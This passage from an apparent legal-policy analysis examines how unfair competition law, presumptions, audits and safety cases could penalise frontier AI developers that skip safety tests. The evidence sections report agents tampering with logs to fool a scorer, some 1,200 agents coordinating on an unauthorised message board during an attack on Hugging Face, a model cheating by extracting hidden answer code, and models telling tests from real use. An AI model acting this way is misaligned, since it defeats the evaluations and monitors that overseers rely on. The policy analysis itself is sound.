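**A technical standard** would let specialists choose the tests and update them without a new statute. Ayobami proposes that a regulator define risk levels by what models can be shown to do. A model would reach the second level, for example, if it could set up basic cloud infrastructure for a web application without step-by-step guidance. Two developers with similar models would then get similar ratings, which vague terms such as "significant uplift" do not ensure. Bank supervision developed similarly. Before 2008, American banks designed their own crisis scenarios. The Federal Reserve later gave them common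 scenarios but let them use their own models to estimate losses.

However, demonstrations go out of date quickly. Ayobami's examples date from April 2025, and many frontier models may have passed the lower levels by now, so such a list needs constant revision. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for avoiding a fixed testing method. The bill sets one goal, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and would license competing verifiers to check whether developers meet it. Verifiers could improve their methods as models change. They might also compete for clients by being lenient, which would create a race to the bottom among verifiers instead of developers. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it discovered the leniency.

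**What a careful developer would have done** is the only one of the five baselines that a developer can fall short of when no statute, promise or standard exists and its competitors are equally careless. Courts have long used this approach. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the judges decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

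A radio was cheap and everyone agreed on what it did, but experts disagree much more about AI tests. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described negotiations over a duty for developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but could not establish what would qualify as "reasonable". The FTC lost the LabMD case partly because its order also left that undefined. This baseline is therefore more useful for identifying a developer that did almost nothing than for choosing between six and eight weeks of testing.

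### A list, an open standard or a presumption

The drafter must also decide who has to prove what. A list of banned practices could include "releasing a model after cancelling a planned outside review". That rule would be easy to apply, but it would punish a developer that cancelled a poor review and arranged a better one. An open standard, such as a duty to test with reasonable care, would let that developer explain itself. But the claimant would then have to show that the testing was inadequate, using records that the developer holds.

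A rebuttable presumption shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer. The claimant proves a simple fact, such as the developer's failure to run a promised test. The court then treats the omission as unfair unless the developer proves that it had an equally good check. The developer can usually prove this more easily than the claimant could disprove it, because the developer knows what it did and has the records.

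The presumption still burdens honest developers, who have to keep good records. Some will lose because they tested well but documented it badly. The presumption is justified only if the fact that triggers it is usually a sign of corner-cutting. A missing test probably meets that standard, but a shorter schedule will become a less reliable sign as automation spreads.

Under American federal law, Congress would have to create a presumption of this kind, because the FTC's policy statements do not bind judges.

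### Guidance one practice at a time

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed in April 2026 that the FTC issue guidance on particular practices instead of trying to describe unfair competition in general. For each practice it intended to challenge, the agency would explain its legal and economic reasons and say which facts about the conduct and the market would matter. It would publish a draft for comment first. The final guidance would not be binding, so the FTC would not need the power to make rules. Over time, these statements would build up into a body of policy.

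The Chamber argues that this would help the FTC as well as businesses. In its view, the agency's defeats in the 1980s show that it does best in court when it challenges specific conduct and explains why competition requires a ban. Public comments would reveal a weak theory before the FTC had spent years on a lawsuit. The agency can also compel companies to supply information confidentially for market studies, so it could learn how developers test before writing anything.

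The Chamber's three suggested subjects are unaccepted invitations to fix prices, deception of technical standards organisations, and non-compete clauses. None concerns AI, but the method could still work for safety tests. The FTC might announce that it will challenge a developer that promises customers a test, skips it and launches earlier as a result. Before any lawsuit, developers could object that a particular test had become useless.

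The FTC has already followed much of this procedure for one AI practice, distorted answers. In a July 2026 proposal, it named the practice, explained its theory and invited comments, though it did so under the law on deception. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) considers the theory fairly aggressive, so the agency can still claim a lot of power through guidance on a single practice.

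The FTC's new question service is much less useful here. Since September 2026, businesses have been able to ask its consumer protection staff about unclear rules. But according to Mondaq's *FTC Opens New Channel For Questions About Its Consumer Protection Rules*, the staff will not decide whether a particular disclosure is "clear and conspicuous". They would presumably be just as unwilling to say whether one week of testing is enough. Legal 500's *New FTC Rule Guidance Program Offers Businesses Answers—and Risks* (2026) warns that the questions and answers could become evidence against the company that asked. Under the Chamber's proposal, the FTC would give its view without being asked, so no developer would have to draw attention to itself.

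The Chamber's proposal has limits. A new FTC majority could withdraw the guidance, and a judge could disagree with it. The Chamber also expects the FTC to use the method only rarely. The subjects the Chamber suggests draw on years of investigations and cases, but there have been almost none on AI testing. The proposal therefore best suits broken promises about testing, because the FTC has long experience with similar claims in other industries.

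### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative draft combines two of the baselines, statutory duties and published commitments, with a rebuttable presumption. It does not come from any existing law or bill.

> **First draft of an illustrative clause**
>
> 1. A frontier AI developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or that the regulator has designated because its model has comparable capabilities.
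> 2. A court shall presume that a frontier AI developer has competed unfairly if it supplied a model after skipping or shortening a safety test, and the time or money saved was likely to draw an appreciable amount of business from a competitor.
> 3. A safety test is any test or outside review that a statute requires, or that the developer's published safety framework promises on the day of release.
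> 4. The developer can rebut the presumption by proving that it used another method at least as likely to find the same dangers, or that it had to act quickly to correct a danger in a model already on sale.
> 5. The regulator may sue. A competitor may also sue, unless its revenue is more than ten times the developer's.
> 6. The court may order the developer to stop supplying the model until it completes the test. Customers who signed before then may leave their contracts without penalty. Only the regulator may seek a fine.

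The presumption applies in the eight-week case because the developer was still promising eight weeks of testing in its framework on the day of release, and the early launch probably decided who won the contract. If the developer skipped the outside review and most tests for dangerous capabilities, it has nothing to rebut the presumption with.

The insurer can then leave the contract and consider the rival's fully tested model. This gives the rival another chance to compete, without a court having to calculate the rival's losses. The remedy works best early, because after a year the insurer may have built so much around the first model that it stays anyway.

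**The developer that automated its tests** also promised eight weeks and took one, so a rival can trigger the presumption. The developer rebuts it with records showing that it ran every planned test on the final model, at least as thoroughly as before. It wins, which is the right result, but it still has to pay for a defence.

Automation might not cover the outside review, because reviewers may need days to invent new attacks however many computers the developer gives them. If they were due six weeks under the framework but had only four days, the developer would need evidence that they had finished their work.

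**The developer that openly revises its framework** publishes a new one before release that requires one week of testing, and tells the insurer. If it dropped tests because better ones had replaced them, the clause rightly doesn't cover it. But the clause doesn't cover it even if it admits that it dropped the outside review because a rival was about to launch, since only the framework in force on the day of release counts under paragraph 3. That result is wrong because, although nobody has deceived the insurer, the policyholders face the same danger as in the eight-week case and the careful rival still loses the contract.

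**The small open-weight developer.** This developer publishes the numbers that make up its trained model (the weights), so anyone can download and run it. It earns 20 million dollars a year from technical support and cannot afford outside testing. It has never published a framework, and no statute requires it to test.

If the developer's model is much weaker than the leading ones, the regulator won't designate it and the clause doesn't apply, which is the right result. But if the model matches the leading ones, the clause still requires nothing, because the developer promised nothing. That is another wrong result, and a worrying one, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

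Requiring the same outside review of everyone would put small developers at a disadvantage. If a review costs 1 million dollars, it takes 5 percent of this developer's revenue but only 0.005 percent of the revenue of a company that earns 20 billion. Large companies could support such a rule to keep small ones out. Ferguson raised this suspicion about AI companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused Silicon Valley's established companies of trying to shape the rules in their favour.

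Paragraph 5 addresses part of this objection by stopping the largest companies from suing much smaller ones, though they could still complain to the regulator, which would decide whether to pursue the complaint. The cost of testing needs a separate answer. The FRONTIER Act would base audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That approach is fair to entrants if it changes who pays for a test, but dangerous if it excuses a small company from testing a very capable model.

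### Repairing the clause

Both wrong answers have the same cause. The clause requires nothing of a developer that promises nothing, unless a statute happens to apply. One addition to paragraph 3 would correct this:

> **Illustrative clause: addition to paragraph 3**
>
> "Safety test" also includes any test on the regulator's minimum list for models of similar capability, whether or not the developer's framework promises it. The regulator shall publish each change to the list 90 days before it takes effect. The regulator shall arrange outside tests for developers with annual revenue below 500 million dollars, for a fee of no more than 1 percent of that revenue.

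The developer that openly revised its framework can now reduce its testing to the minimum but no further. If the list includes an outside review, dropping the review to beat a rival triggers the presumption. The small developer must also obtain a review but pays at most $200,000. Public money or a charge on larger developers would cover the remaining $800,000. The results for the eight-week case and the automated tests do not change.

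The repaired clause still has weaknesses. Ninety days is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks, though shorter notice would make it harder for developers to comply. A small developer might also have to wait for the regulator's testers while larger competitors used their own. The regulator could let the small developer go ahead without them after a fixed delay, but if the model were open-weight, nobody could reverse the risk this created.

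### Whether to regulate safety directly

The most serious objection to using unfair competition law at all is that a regulator that writes a list of compulsory tests could enforce the list itself, without asking whether anyone lost a customer. A safety regulator can act before release, protect strangers who might suffer from an attack, and deal with a dominant developer that has no rival to complain. It can also supervise models that a company is still testing, which the clause does not cover.

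In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for direct regulation, with a process for setting safety standards, reports to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through a supervisory authority or licences. They also warned that a badly designed system could hold back innovation or move too slowly for the technology. WLRN reported that under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A court in an unfair competition case would normally get involved much later.

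A practical advantage of unfair competition law is that it already exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for mandatory frameworks on frontier risks, but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. The accord that AI company leaders signed with President Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Reuters reported Trump's view that existing authorities have adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

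Federal policy makes those tools harder to use. Holland & Knight notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to ensure that investigations begun under the previous administration did not rest on theories that unduly burden AI innovation. Under that policy, the FTC could probably still pursue a case over broken promises, but it probably would not bring one arguing that a developer should have tested more than it promised.

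Direct regulation is the better way to set the minimum, because tests are required mainly to protect people, many of whom are outside the market. Unfair competition law can add to regulation by holding developers to promises above the minimum and by giving a careful rival a way to win back customers, which a fine paid to the government does not do. Congress would have to create the compulsory list, but the FTC could start acting against broken promises now, with guidance of the kind the Chamber proposes.

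## Proving that a developer cut corners

A rule against corner-cutting is useful only if someone can prove that a developer broke it. In the eight-week case, the claimant has to show what testing the developer planned, what it actually did, and why the difference mattered for safety. Depending on the law, the claimant may also have to show that the developer skipped the tests to get ahead of a competitor, and that doing so won it business or harmed a rival.

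| What the claimant must show | Main evidence | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What testing the developer planned** | Safety framework, internal schedules, bookings with outside testers | Anyone can read the framework; the developer and its testers hold the rest | Schedules often include spare time, and staff change them for good reasons |
| **What testing it did** | Test logs, computing records, system card | Mostly the developer | Testers may have used an earlier version of the model, and a summary can leave out bad results |
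| **Why the difference mattered** | Results of running the missing tests later, incidents after release | The developer and outside experts | Newer methods can find faults that nobody could have found at launch |
| **That competition was the reason** | Messages, minutes, launch calendars | The developer | Almost every company writes about beating its rivals |
| **That it won business** | Bids, purchasing records, sales figures | The customer and both sellers | Customers may hide or misremember their reasons |

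If the claimant shows each of these five elements with 80 percent probability, and the elements are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Civil courts usually consider each element separately, so a claimant could win a case that is probably wrong as a whole. The chance is often higher than that in practice, because the same evidence can support several elements. For example, a message telling staff to drop a test so that the insurer will sign is evidence of both the omission and the reason for it.

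### Plans, logs and messages

Some of the best evidence of what a developer planned may be outside its control. If the developer booked an outside review for six weeks and cancelled it after four days, the reviewers have the emails showing this. A cloud supplier knows how much computing power the developer reserved and how much it used.

A New York subpoena to OpenAI covered product road maps and testing records, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Comparing the two could reveal whether managers chose a launch date before they had any test results. Companies often set dates this early, so the date alone proves little. It matters more whether a bad result could still have delayed the launch.

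Test logs are usually more reliable than people's memories, but AI systems now produce some of them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the attack to trick the program that scored their work. An investigator should therefore also check records that the model could not reach, such as computing bills.

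Motive is harder to establish. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will release products they have not tested enough (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Her warning is a reason to examine the industry, but it is not evidence about any particular launch. A message such as "we have to beat them to this customer" is not evidence either, because a careful company might also send it.

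An exchange about the missing test itself is much better evidence. If the testers wrote that the outside review was essential and a manager replied that the insurer would not wait, the reason for skipping it is fairly clear. If the manager instead replied that a newer test covered the same danger, the claimant would have to show that this was untrue.

Developers can have lawful reasons to hurry other than competition, such as repairing a model already on sale or supplying one that helps hospitals find flaws in their software before criminals do. Because most decisions have several causes, a court could ask whether the developer would have run the test it skipped if no rival had been close. Its earlier launches may help answer that, for instance if it skipped outside review only when a competitor was about to release something. A rule that required competition to be the sole motive would almost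 never apply, and one that required it only to play some part would cover nearly every launch.

### Why testing is hard to measure

The number of weeks a developer spent testing is easy to count but is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. A set of questions that takes one computer six weeks to run takes a thousand computers about an hour, with the same results. It is more useful to know which dangers the developer tested for, which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it made, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

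No number of attempts makes testing complete. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. A hundred test conversations have about a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. If the dangerous answer comes up once in a million conversations, testers need about three million for the same 95 percent chance. Users of a popular product could have that many conversations in a day.

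Results also depend on how testers score a model's attempts. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In a lawsuit, the developer could cite METR's lowest estimate and its opponent could cite the highest.

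Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, the research programme MATS and the evaluation group Apollo Research gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from ordinary use (The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, where humans scored 0.996. The models also tended to mistake ordinary use for tests.

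The study measured whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave better when they do. If they do behave better, a developer can have complete and honest test records for a dangerous product. Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem before 2015, when their software detected emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner. Investigators could prove an intention to cheat because Volkswagen's engineers had installed that software. But a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company wanting it to.

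Some tests are faulty. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to break into programs. The outside investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. In a 2025 study, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues checked MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined. A model may score low on questions like these because it knows little about viruses or because the answer key is wrong.

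Alarming test results also need careful handling as evidence. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests of whether models scheme, meaning secretly work against the people using them. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the institute's view that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers got models to threaten blackmail after deliberately closing off other options. The researchers reasonably defend such tests as a way to learn what a model can do. But a claimant who showed a judge the blackmail message without explaining how the researchers obtained it would give a misleading picture of the product.

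Evaluators agree that their methods are limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results beyond the settings tested. A developer could cite that remark to argue that skipping a test did no harm. The argument has some force, but even an unreliable test finds some faults, and the developer had thought the skipped test worth planning. A claimant will find it much easier to prove that a promised test is missing than to persuade a court that the completed tests were too few.

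### What the missing tests would have found

A court could appoint an expert to run the missing tests on the released model, using only methods available at the time. If the expert finds a serious fault, the omission clearly mattered. If the expert finds none, the developer took a chance and was lucky, and the result would be a good defence to a claim that requires likely injury, such as an FTC unfairness case, but a poor one under a rule that forbids skipping the test.

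The expert needs access to the model and may not get it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the outside investigators could not question it. There are good safety reasons to lock up such a model. Legislators could require developers to preserve an exact copy of each released model for several years and let a court's expert test it on the developer's premises.

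After an accident, people tend to think that it was easier to foresee than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated this in a 1995 experiment about a city that could have paid for precautions against a flood. Of the participants who knew only what the city had known in advance, 24 percent thought it should have paid, compared with 57 percent of those who learned that the flood had happened.

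The California Attorney General calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues in part that OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are weak evidence, since a company can expect attacks in general without expecting its own test environment to fail in July. His allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks is stronger, if he can prove it. A court can reduce hindsight bias by asking independent experts to judge the testing from records made before launch, without telling them what happened later.

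The opposite mistake is to assume that skipped tests were harmless because nothing has gone wrong, as in the eight-week case. Someone whose use of the model would lead to harm may not have tried it yet.

### Whether speed won the customer

In the two-developer example, a developer has a 50 percent chance of beating a careful rival if it tests, and an 80 percent chance if it skips testing. Of every 80 contracts it wins after skipping tests, it would have won about 50 anyway, so for any one contract it is more likely than not that the skipped tests made no difference. A court that requires the rival to prove that skipping tests more likely than not caused its loss will rule against the rival every time, even though the rival loses 30 contracts in every hundred because of corner-cutting.

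A court can avoid that result by compensating the rival for a lost chance, as French law allows. The court may also have better evidence than averages. In the eight-week case, the insurer was ready to sign with whichever company delivered first, which is nearly conclusive evidence.

Most buyers consider price, performance and compatibility with their existing software, and large buyers often give each offer a score. Suppose the insurer gave the developer 82 points, including 5 for early delivery, and the rival 79. Without those 5 points, the developer would have had 77 and lost. The score sheet is useful evidence if the insurer completed it before choosing, but some buyers fill one in afterwards to justify their decision. The insurer's testimony may also be unreliable, because it will not want to tell its policyholders that it bought a model for its delivery date.

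When a developer sells subscriptions to millions of people, investigators would have to rely on sales figures. They could look at how many customers joined during the seven weeks before the rival launched and how many left once they had a choice. But a launch also brings advertising and press coverage, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the head start.

### When most warnings are wrong

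A regulator cannot investigate every release in detail, so it would look for warning signs, such as a test schedule much shorter than the previous release's. Suppose developers cut corners on 20 of 100 releases. The warning sign appears in 16 of those 20 (80 percent). It also appears in 24 of the other 80 (30 percent), perhaps because the developers automated their tests. The regulator flags 40 releases, but developers cut corners on only 16 of those, or 40 percent.

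The sign is wrong more often than right because there are four times as many careful releases as careless ones. If half of all releases were careless, the same sign would flag 40 careless releases and 15 careful ones, so 73 percent of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true share for frontier models or, therefore, how far to trust such a sign.

A short schedule therefore justifies asking for records, but not punishing anyone. Suppose the regulator asks all 40 developers to explain what they did. Of the 16 that cut corners, 12 cannot give a satisfactory answer and 4 persuade the regulator otherwise. Of the 24 careful ones, 21 have good records and 3 do not. The regulator accuses 15 developers and is right about 12 of them, or 80 percent. In total, 8 of the 20 careless developers escape accusation.

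The follow-up helps because the records contain new information. An employee's complaint that the schedule was short would add much less, since the regulator already knew that.

### What wrongful fines do to deterrence

In the two-developer example, a developer gained $25 million by skipping tests, so a fine had to exceed $250 million to deter this if investigators caught one offender in ten. That calculation assumed that investigators never fine careful developers.

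Suppose the regulator also wrongly fines careful developers 5 percent of the time. Full testing then reduces the chance of a fine from 10 percent to 5 percent, instead of to zero. A fine deters corner-cutting only if 5 percent of it is more than 25 million, so it must exceed 500 million, twice the earlier figure.

With a fine of 500 million, each careful developer expects to lose 25 million to wrongful fines, which reduces its expected profit from 45 million to 20 million when its rival also tests. If the rival skips testing, the careful developer's expected profit falls from 15 million to a loss of 10 million, so it would do better not to compete for the contract. If the regulator fined careful and careless developers equally often, no fine, however large, would encourage testing.

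Better evidence helps more than larger fines. If investigators caught half of all offenders and still wrongly fined 5 percent of careful developers, a fine of about 56 million would be enough to deter cutting corners. A careful developer would then expect to lose less than 3 million.

### Getting the records

A rival that sues in an American court can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but usually only after a judge finds its claim plausible. The Supreme Court set that requirement in a 2007 antitrust case, partly because answering such demands is expensive. The rival therefore needs some facts about the missing tests before it can see the records. German law gives claimants much less access to an opponent's files, although a court may expect a defendant to explain facts that only the defendant knows.

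Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows what outsiders can find on their own. The fund and three other non-profits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. They begin with incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, for which they cite news coverage. The coverage is evidence that models acted without permission, but it doesn't show which tests a company dropped or why.

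Public agencies can demand documents before they sue. The FTC has done so in its consumer protection investigation, and California has served subpoenas on OpenAI. If an agency is unhappy with the answers, as California is, it may have to ask a judge to enforce its demand, which can take months.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers to obtain evidence. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and some of them covered model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that developers risk fines if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the information is insufficient, the office can test the model itself. But the office investigates breaches of the AI Act, and a rival would still have to persuade someone to share the results.

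Trade secrets limit how these records can be used. A log showing how testers got past a model's safeguards may also reveal how the developer trained it. American judges often let only outside lawyers and experts read such material, which protects the developer but excludes the rival's engineers, who would understand the logs best. A court should be suspicious of a claimant that asks for far more technical detail than it needs, because the claimant may be suing to learn how its competitor's model works.

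The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to write less down. In Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, a federal judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume that chat messages Google had failed to preserve would have hurt its case. Such an instruction discourages companies from deleting records, but it doesn't help when nobody recorded the conversation. Writing less down can also harm safety, because an engineer who is afraid to write "this result worries me" may never warn the people who could fix the problem.

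Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a short, standard record of each planned test and each change to the plan, including who approved the change and why. A missing entry would count against the developer. Staff could still write a false reason, but they would have to do so when the plan changed, before they knew what investigators would find.

### Insiders and incident reports

Employees can explain what the documents leave out. They may know that a manager cancelled a review in a meeting, or that the team ran a test but nobody read the results. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations. Employees' accounts still need checking, because each person sees only part of the work. OpenAI staff, for example, disagreed about whether one week was enough to test GPT-4o.

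Speaking up can be risky for employees. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that is accurate, investigators will hear from fewer witnesses, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

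Incident reports are useful evidence because companies rarely invent failures. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* admits that existing safeguards failed, and the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. However, a company that writes its own report decides how broadly to describe the problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

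The number of incidents a developer records is a poor guide to how careful it is. A developer with good monitoring may record 80 incidents while one that barely looks for them records 5. An agency that treated the higher number as proof of carelessness would punish the first developer for its better monitoring.

### Outside investigators and evaluators

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of an AI incident so far. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They reconstructed how about 1,200 agents in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised message board.

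OpenAI invited the investigators and decided which period to count as the incident. METR (2026) had planned only two days on site, but OpenAI asked the investigators back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had noted gaps in an earlier draft. The extra visits are to OpenAI's credit, but they also show that a first set of records can be incomplete. A less cooperative company might not have provided more.

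The investigators could not read everything in that time, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. OpenAI provided the computing for the analysis, which was worth about $400,000 at its prices. A small rival would find that hard to pay for.

Such an investigation is good evidence of what the agents did and which safeguards failed. It contains much less about why managers accepted the risk, because the investigators were studying the agents' behaviour. A court would need internal messages and testimony to establish the managers' reasons.

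An ordinary audit is easier to use as proof. An auditor can compare the tests a developer promised with its logs and report which are missing, without deciding how much testing would be enough. But auditors depend on the companies that pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outsider given broad access to work inside the company, is the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. A judge would probably give an audit more weight if a regulator chose the auditor and developers paid through a common fund.

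Embedded evaluators can see events as they happen, including a decision to drop a test. How useful they are as a source of proof depends on what they may publish:

- **The OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026.** METR and Redwood each sent one researcher and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). They had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the problems they found.
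- **METR at Anthropic, October 2026.** METR's researchers have access similar to an employee's and can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove certain information, such as sensitive customer data, but they may tell the public that they removed something (Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier still need its permission to publish.

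The Anthropic arrangement is better for anyone who later needs evidence, because a reader at least knows that something is missing. But Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would rather have the six than not, but expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. If they report no missing tests, that may be because they didn't have time to look.

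Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a competitor. One proposal is to have company staff watch evaluators work, and another is to bar them from working at two developers at once (Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*). Employees would be less willing to talk to evaluators if company staff were watching. Limiting evaluators to one developer at a time would make it harder to establish common practice, because having the same people examine several developers helps. METR examined several in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

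None of these arrangements was designed to produce evidence for competitors. If evaluators regularly had to testify against developers that gave them access, developers would show them less. Legislators could let evaluators report missing tests to a regulator confidentially, and require rivals to prove their claims from the developer's own records.

### Making the developer prove its case

The EU's new Product Liability Directive has a rebuttable presumption similar to the illustrative clause's, for people injured by products. It covers software and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. Competitors cannot use the directive, but it is an example of how to help a claimant who can't see inside a complex product.

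The base-rate example of 100 releases shows why the developer needs a real chance to answer. If the regulator fined all 40 developers it had flagged, 80 percent of careless developers and 30 percent of careful ones would pay. A fine just above 50 million would deter corner-cutting, but a careful developer would expect to lose 15 million on each release. If the regulator fined only the 15 that could not explain themselves, 60 percent of careless developers and about 4 percent of careful ones would pay. A fine of 45 million would then be enough to deter corner-cutting, and a careful developer would expect to lose less than 2 million on each release.

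That result assumes that 21 of the 24 careful developers have good records. Small companies with few administrative staff would be the most likely to lack good records, so they would benefit most from a standard record of each test.

Legislators could go further and require a safety case before release. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For a frontier model, the developer might argue that the model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, list the tests that support this, and explain any gaps. The developer would file the document with a regulator before launch, so that nobody could change the reasons afterwards.

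In the eight-week case, the developer would have to explain in writing why one week was enough. If it had automated its tests, this would be easy. If it had dropped the outside review, it would have to admit the gap or conceal it, and a false statement to a regulator is much easier to prove than inadequate testing. If it admitted the gap, the regulator would have to decide whether the remaining evidence was good enough. Competent reviewers could disagree about that, because there is no agreed standard for frontier models.

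A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that caused the fire. An AI developer that has promised a customer a delivery date also has a reason to assume from the start that its system is safe. The reviewer therefore needs enough time and expertise to challenge the safety case, and the power to delay the launch.

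## Safety codes agreed among competitors

Experts have not agreed on how much testing a frontier model needs, so developers could try to agree on a code themselves. They know the tests better than legislators do and could revise the code whenever the technology changed. They might also profit from it. In the two-developer example, each company was $5 million better off if both tested than if neither did.

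The code needs a penalty, because each developer would still gain by breaking a bare promise. Without help from a government, the obvious penalty is for the other companies to stop doing business with the offender, but competition law is especially strict about such boycotts.

The code itself is also suspect under competition law. Suppose each developer spends $30 million a year releasing three models, and they agree in the name of safety to release only two. Each saves $10 million and keeps its share of the customers, who get worse models than they would have had. The developers save the same amount whether the third model would have been dangerous or harmless, so their support for the agreement is poor evidence that it protects anyone.

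In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Some, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason.

### Poultry dealers and a code with the force of law

In the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, Congress let trade associations define unfair competition by writing "codes of fair competition". Once President Roosevelt approved a code, breaking it was a crime and counted as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act.

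The Schechter brothers ran a poultry business in Brooklyn. A jury convicted them of breaking New York's Live Poultry Code by, among other things, letting customers pick out particular birds and selling a chicken unfit to eat. In Schechter (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions. Congress had not defined "fair competition" or given the President a real standard for approving codes. The Court said that handing lawmaking power to trade associations was "unknown to our law". It contrasted the codes with the FTC's process, in which the agency hears evidence about particular conduct and judges can review the result.

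Congress therefore could not give legal force to whatever safety code the leading AI developers adopt, but it could let them propose rules to an agency. In 1940 the Court upheld a statute under which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Schechter does not stop developers from signing a voluntary code, but antitrust law is an obstacle to one.

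### Dressmakers who punished copying

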